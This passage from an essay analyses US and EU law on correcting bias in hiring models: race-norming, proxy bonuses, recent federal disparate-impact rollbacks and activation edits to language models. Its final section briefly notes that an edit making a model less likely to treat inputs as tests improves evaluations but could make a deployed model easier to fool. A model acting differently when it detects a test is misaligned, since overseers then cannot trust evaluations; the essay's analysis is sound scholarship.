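One compromise is to use race or sex when building the model but not when using it to evaluate applicants. Some scholars consider this lawful because the same formula applies to every applicant. Kim reports that several vendors of hiring software advertise this approach.

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) identifies two problems with the compromise. If other columns correlate with the protected attribute, the model can learn to use them to treat the groups differently. It also treats members of the same group differently, because it helps people whose records look typical of the favoured group, whether or not they belong to it. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives an example from the 2017 paper, in which a model reaches parity by favouring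 applicants in sub-fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human–computer interaction, over those in sub-fields with more men, such as machine learning.

Suppose 70% of women and 30% of men apply in the first field, the rest apply in the second, and men score 8 points higher on average. A bonus of b points for the first field raises women's average by 0.7b and men's by 0.3b, so a 20-point bonus closes the gap. The 30% of men in that field get 20 points they didn't need, and the 30% of women in the second field get no bonus. Openly adding 8 points to every woman's score would close the same gap with a much smaller change. This fits Lipton and colleagues' general finding that hiding the attribute gives a worse trade-off between accuracy and equal outcomes.

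The law could reasonably prefer the hidden method because it doesn't label individuals, but the designers' purpose also counts, and they chose the bonus to move women up. Kim points out that a designer would plainly break the law by using race to find close proxies for a disfavoured group and then training a model to exclude its members. When the aim is to help, Kim thinks the answer is uncertain and depends on the designer's reasons. Dropping a feature because it records biased police practices is easier to defend than automatically dropping features until the selection rates match.

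### The federal government changes its position

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. Workers could still sue on their own, but the EEOC would no longer help investigate these claims.

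In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations. It could do this by rule because, in its view, Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination and Congress has never amended it to cover disparate impact. Disparate-impact liability is harder to remove from Title VII because Congress added it to the statute.

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026) concludes that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines on hiring tests, the source of the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, wrote it at the request of the EEOC's chair. The opinion mainly argues that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, the government may not pressure employers into doing so. Nearly every job requirement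 affects some group more than another, the office reasons, so an employer who risks liability for unequal results will track results by race and adjust decisions to make them more equal.

The office reads the statute more narrowly, as a means of detecting practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination, but does not declare it void. It models this reading on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a section of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. On the office's reading, an employer needs only a rational business reason for a practice, and courts should presume that ordinary requirements are job-related. A worker must prove that the particular practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that has less impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. The office also rejects the guidelines'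 requirements for studies showing that a test is valid, which include 34 items of "essential" documentation for one type of study.

Agencies customarily treat such opinions as binding, but courts do not have to follow them. Neither an opinion nor an executive order can repeal a statute, so a judge hearing a private lawsuit must still apply *Griggs* and the 1991 Act as the courts interpret them.

Critics can draw several objections from the cases and statutes that the Office of Legal Counsel discusses. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about the company, but it isn't the reason the Court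 gave. The office also lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation as presumptively job-related, although Duke Power lost the case over those two requirements.

The office also reads "business necessity" generously for employers, as covering practices that are merely convenient or helpful. But Congress said in the 1991 Act that it meant to codify the concept as *Griggs* and other cases had defined it before a 1989 decision that favoured employers. If disparate impact covers only probable intentional discrimination, it adds little to the separate ban on disparate treatment. The dissenting justices in *Callais* made a similar complaint when they compared the majority's standard to requiring evidence of discriminatory intent.

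The constitutional worry has more support. Justice Scalia raised it in *Ricci*, and the majority expressly left open whether a fear of disparate-impact liability could ever justify discriminatory treatment under the Constitution. In 2015, the Court warned that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants towards quotas, but it still accepted disparate-impact claims in housing and relied on safeguards to limit them.

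The office's reading removes the main defence for repair. *Ricci* lets an employer act on race if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. Under the office's reading, any plausible connection with the job defeats such a case, so an employer with a reasonably predictive model can almost never have that evidence.

The office also widens the prohibition by treating a neutral rule as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to alter the racial balance. This would rule out Bent's suggestion of using neighbourhoods instead of race to correct a model, which he compared to a Texas policy of admitting the top 10% of students from every high school. The support for this step is weaker, since one of the two authorities the office cites is a dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case.

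Developers may also find the opinion hard to follow. Under it, an employer risks liability by refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but have different selection rates. Someone has to compare the models' results by race to find out whether one is a better alternative, and choosing a model because of that comparison comes close to what the office condemns elsewhere.

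The EEOC has moved in the same direction as the office. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), it voted 2–1 in December to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not have supplied all the labels that repair needs. But a firm that no longer has to compile such figures is less likely to notice a disparity.

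Some states have instead adopted new rules against disparate impact. California's rules, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law, including its ban on disparate impact, to automated hiring systems. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. Employers in these states still have reason to measure selection rates, but no state can require race-norming, because Title VII forbids the practice and overrides any state law that requires it.

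The office's opinion expressly leaves out age discrimination, which is one of the claims in the best-known lawsuit over automated screening, *Mobley v. Workday*. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed that claim, on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, to go forward as a collective action.

### The European rule on sensitive data

European law approaches the problem through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation normally forbids organisations to process data on race, religion, health and some other sensitive matters. Without data on race, a developer may be unable to measure or correct a racial bias. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

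The conditions are strict. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must restrict access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It must not share them with other parties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them.

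These conditions suit some methods much better than others. A provider can fit a single map on labelled data, delete the labels and keep using the map. A group-aware map needs the label of every new applicant, so the provider never finishes the correction and never reaches the point of deleting the labels. Sex and age are not specially protected data, so repairing for them does not need this exception.

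The European rule lets a provider use racial data to look for bias and correct it, but it does not establish that a particular correction is fair to the applicants it disadvantages. European and national equality laws still govern the hiring decision.

### Edits inside a model

The American cases concern scores, cut-offs and promotion lists, which are quite different from an edit to a network's activations. In 2022, Kim found no case law even on more ordinary corrections to algorithms. The wording of section 703(l) is still a useful starting point. A court would have to decide whether the model's output is the result of an employment test, whether the edit alters that result, and whether it does so on the basis of race.

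The edit that Karvonen and Marks applied to hiring models alters results, but it uses one formula for every applicant and no record of anyone's race, so it lacks the feature that makes race-norming an easy case. A challenger could reply that the edit still amounts to inferring race and acting on the inference, because the researchers found the direction by comparing prompts labelled by race. The challenger could add that the edit tends to push résumés with Black names one way and those with white names the other.

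Covering the names on paper résumés seems a closer comparison. Whoever covers them has to know which words could reveal race, but covering them makes race matter less. Even the Office of Legal Counsel counts blind auditions among ordinary, job-related practices.

Gorsuch's test also supports the edit. When Karvonen and Marks changed only the names and pronouns on a résumé, the unedited models' decisions sometimes changed, mostly in favour of Black applicants and women. The people with a complaint were therefore mostly white applicants and men, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority groups on the same terms as everyone else. An employer who knows about such a preference and does not edit the model may be taking a greater legal risk than one who does.

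Whether an edit is unlawful discrimination could depend on its aim. Karvonen and Marks wanted identical résumés to get the same decision. If a developer instead adjusted an edit until Black and white applicants in a real pool had equal selection rates, the purpose would be racial balance, and both Kim and the Office of Legal Counsel would be suspicious of it. LEACE, like Karvonen and Marks's edit, applies the same map to everyone, but it raises a related problem. When race correlates with qualifications, equalising the groups' average activations can make the scores of equally qualified applicants differ by race, as happened with chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Some steering methods guess a group label for each activation and move only one group's activations. These methods still use a group-aware map, and guessing the label doesn't make it legally safer.

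An executive order of December 2025 objected to state laws that require AI models to alter their "truthful outputs", and singled out Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides such laws. The order targets state requirements, so it does not stop an employer from editing a model voluntarily.

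It is also unclear what would make a hiring model's output truthful. A recommendation to interview an applicant is neither true nor false. A prediction of job performance can be accurate, but Title VII forbids an employer to act on race even if taking it into account would improve the prediction. Data repair is easier to call untruthful than an activation edit, because it replaces a recorded score of 500 with a 625 that nobody earned. The employer can reduce this problem by keeping the original record and clearly labelling the repaired one.

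### Edits against toxicity or deception

Discrimination law does not protect toxic text or a model's tendency to deceive, so it does not govern edits to reduce them. Some questions courts ask about race-conscious measures are still useful here. *Ricci* required evidence of a real problem before the employer acted, and under the 1991 Act, courts consider whether an equally effective alternative would do less harm. A developer can likewise show that the unedited model misbehaves and that an instruction or an output filter would not work as well as an edit.

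The purpose of an edit matters because the same vector can be used for different things. Making a model less likely to treat an input as a test may make an evaluation more informative, but the same edit in a released product would make the model easier to fool. Disclosure also matters, because people cannot contest a change they don't know about. The EU requires a record of why a correction was necessary, and the same requirement would be a sensible minimum for these edits.

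The dispute over race-norming was largely about who is harmed by errors, and that is the part of it most relevant to editing representations. Errors in a toxicity edit harm people whose harmless writing resembles abuse. If the classifier used to fit the edit often mistakes African-American English for toxic text, the edited model may handle that dialect badly. If an employer then uses the model to rate applicants' writing, Black applicants could get lower ratings for reasons unrelated to the job, and discrimination law would apply.
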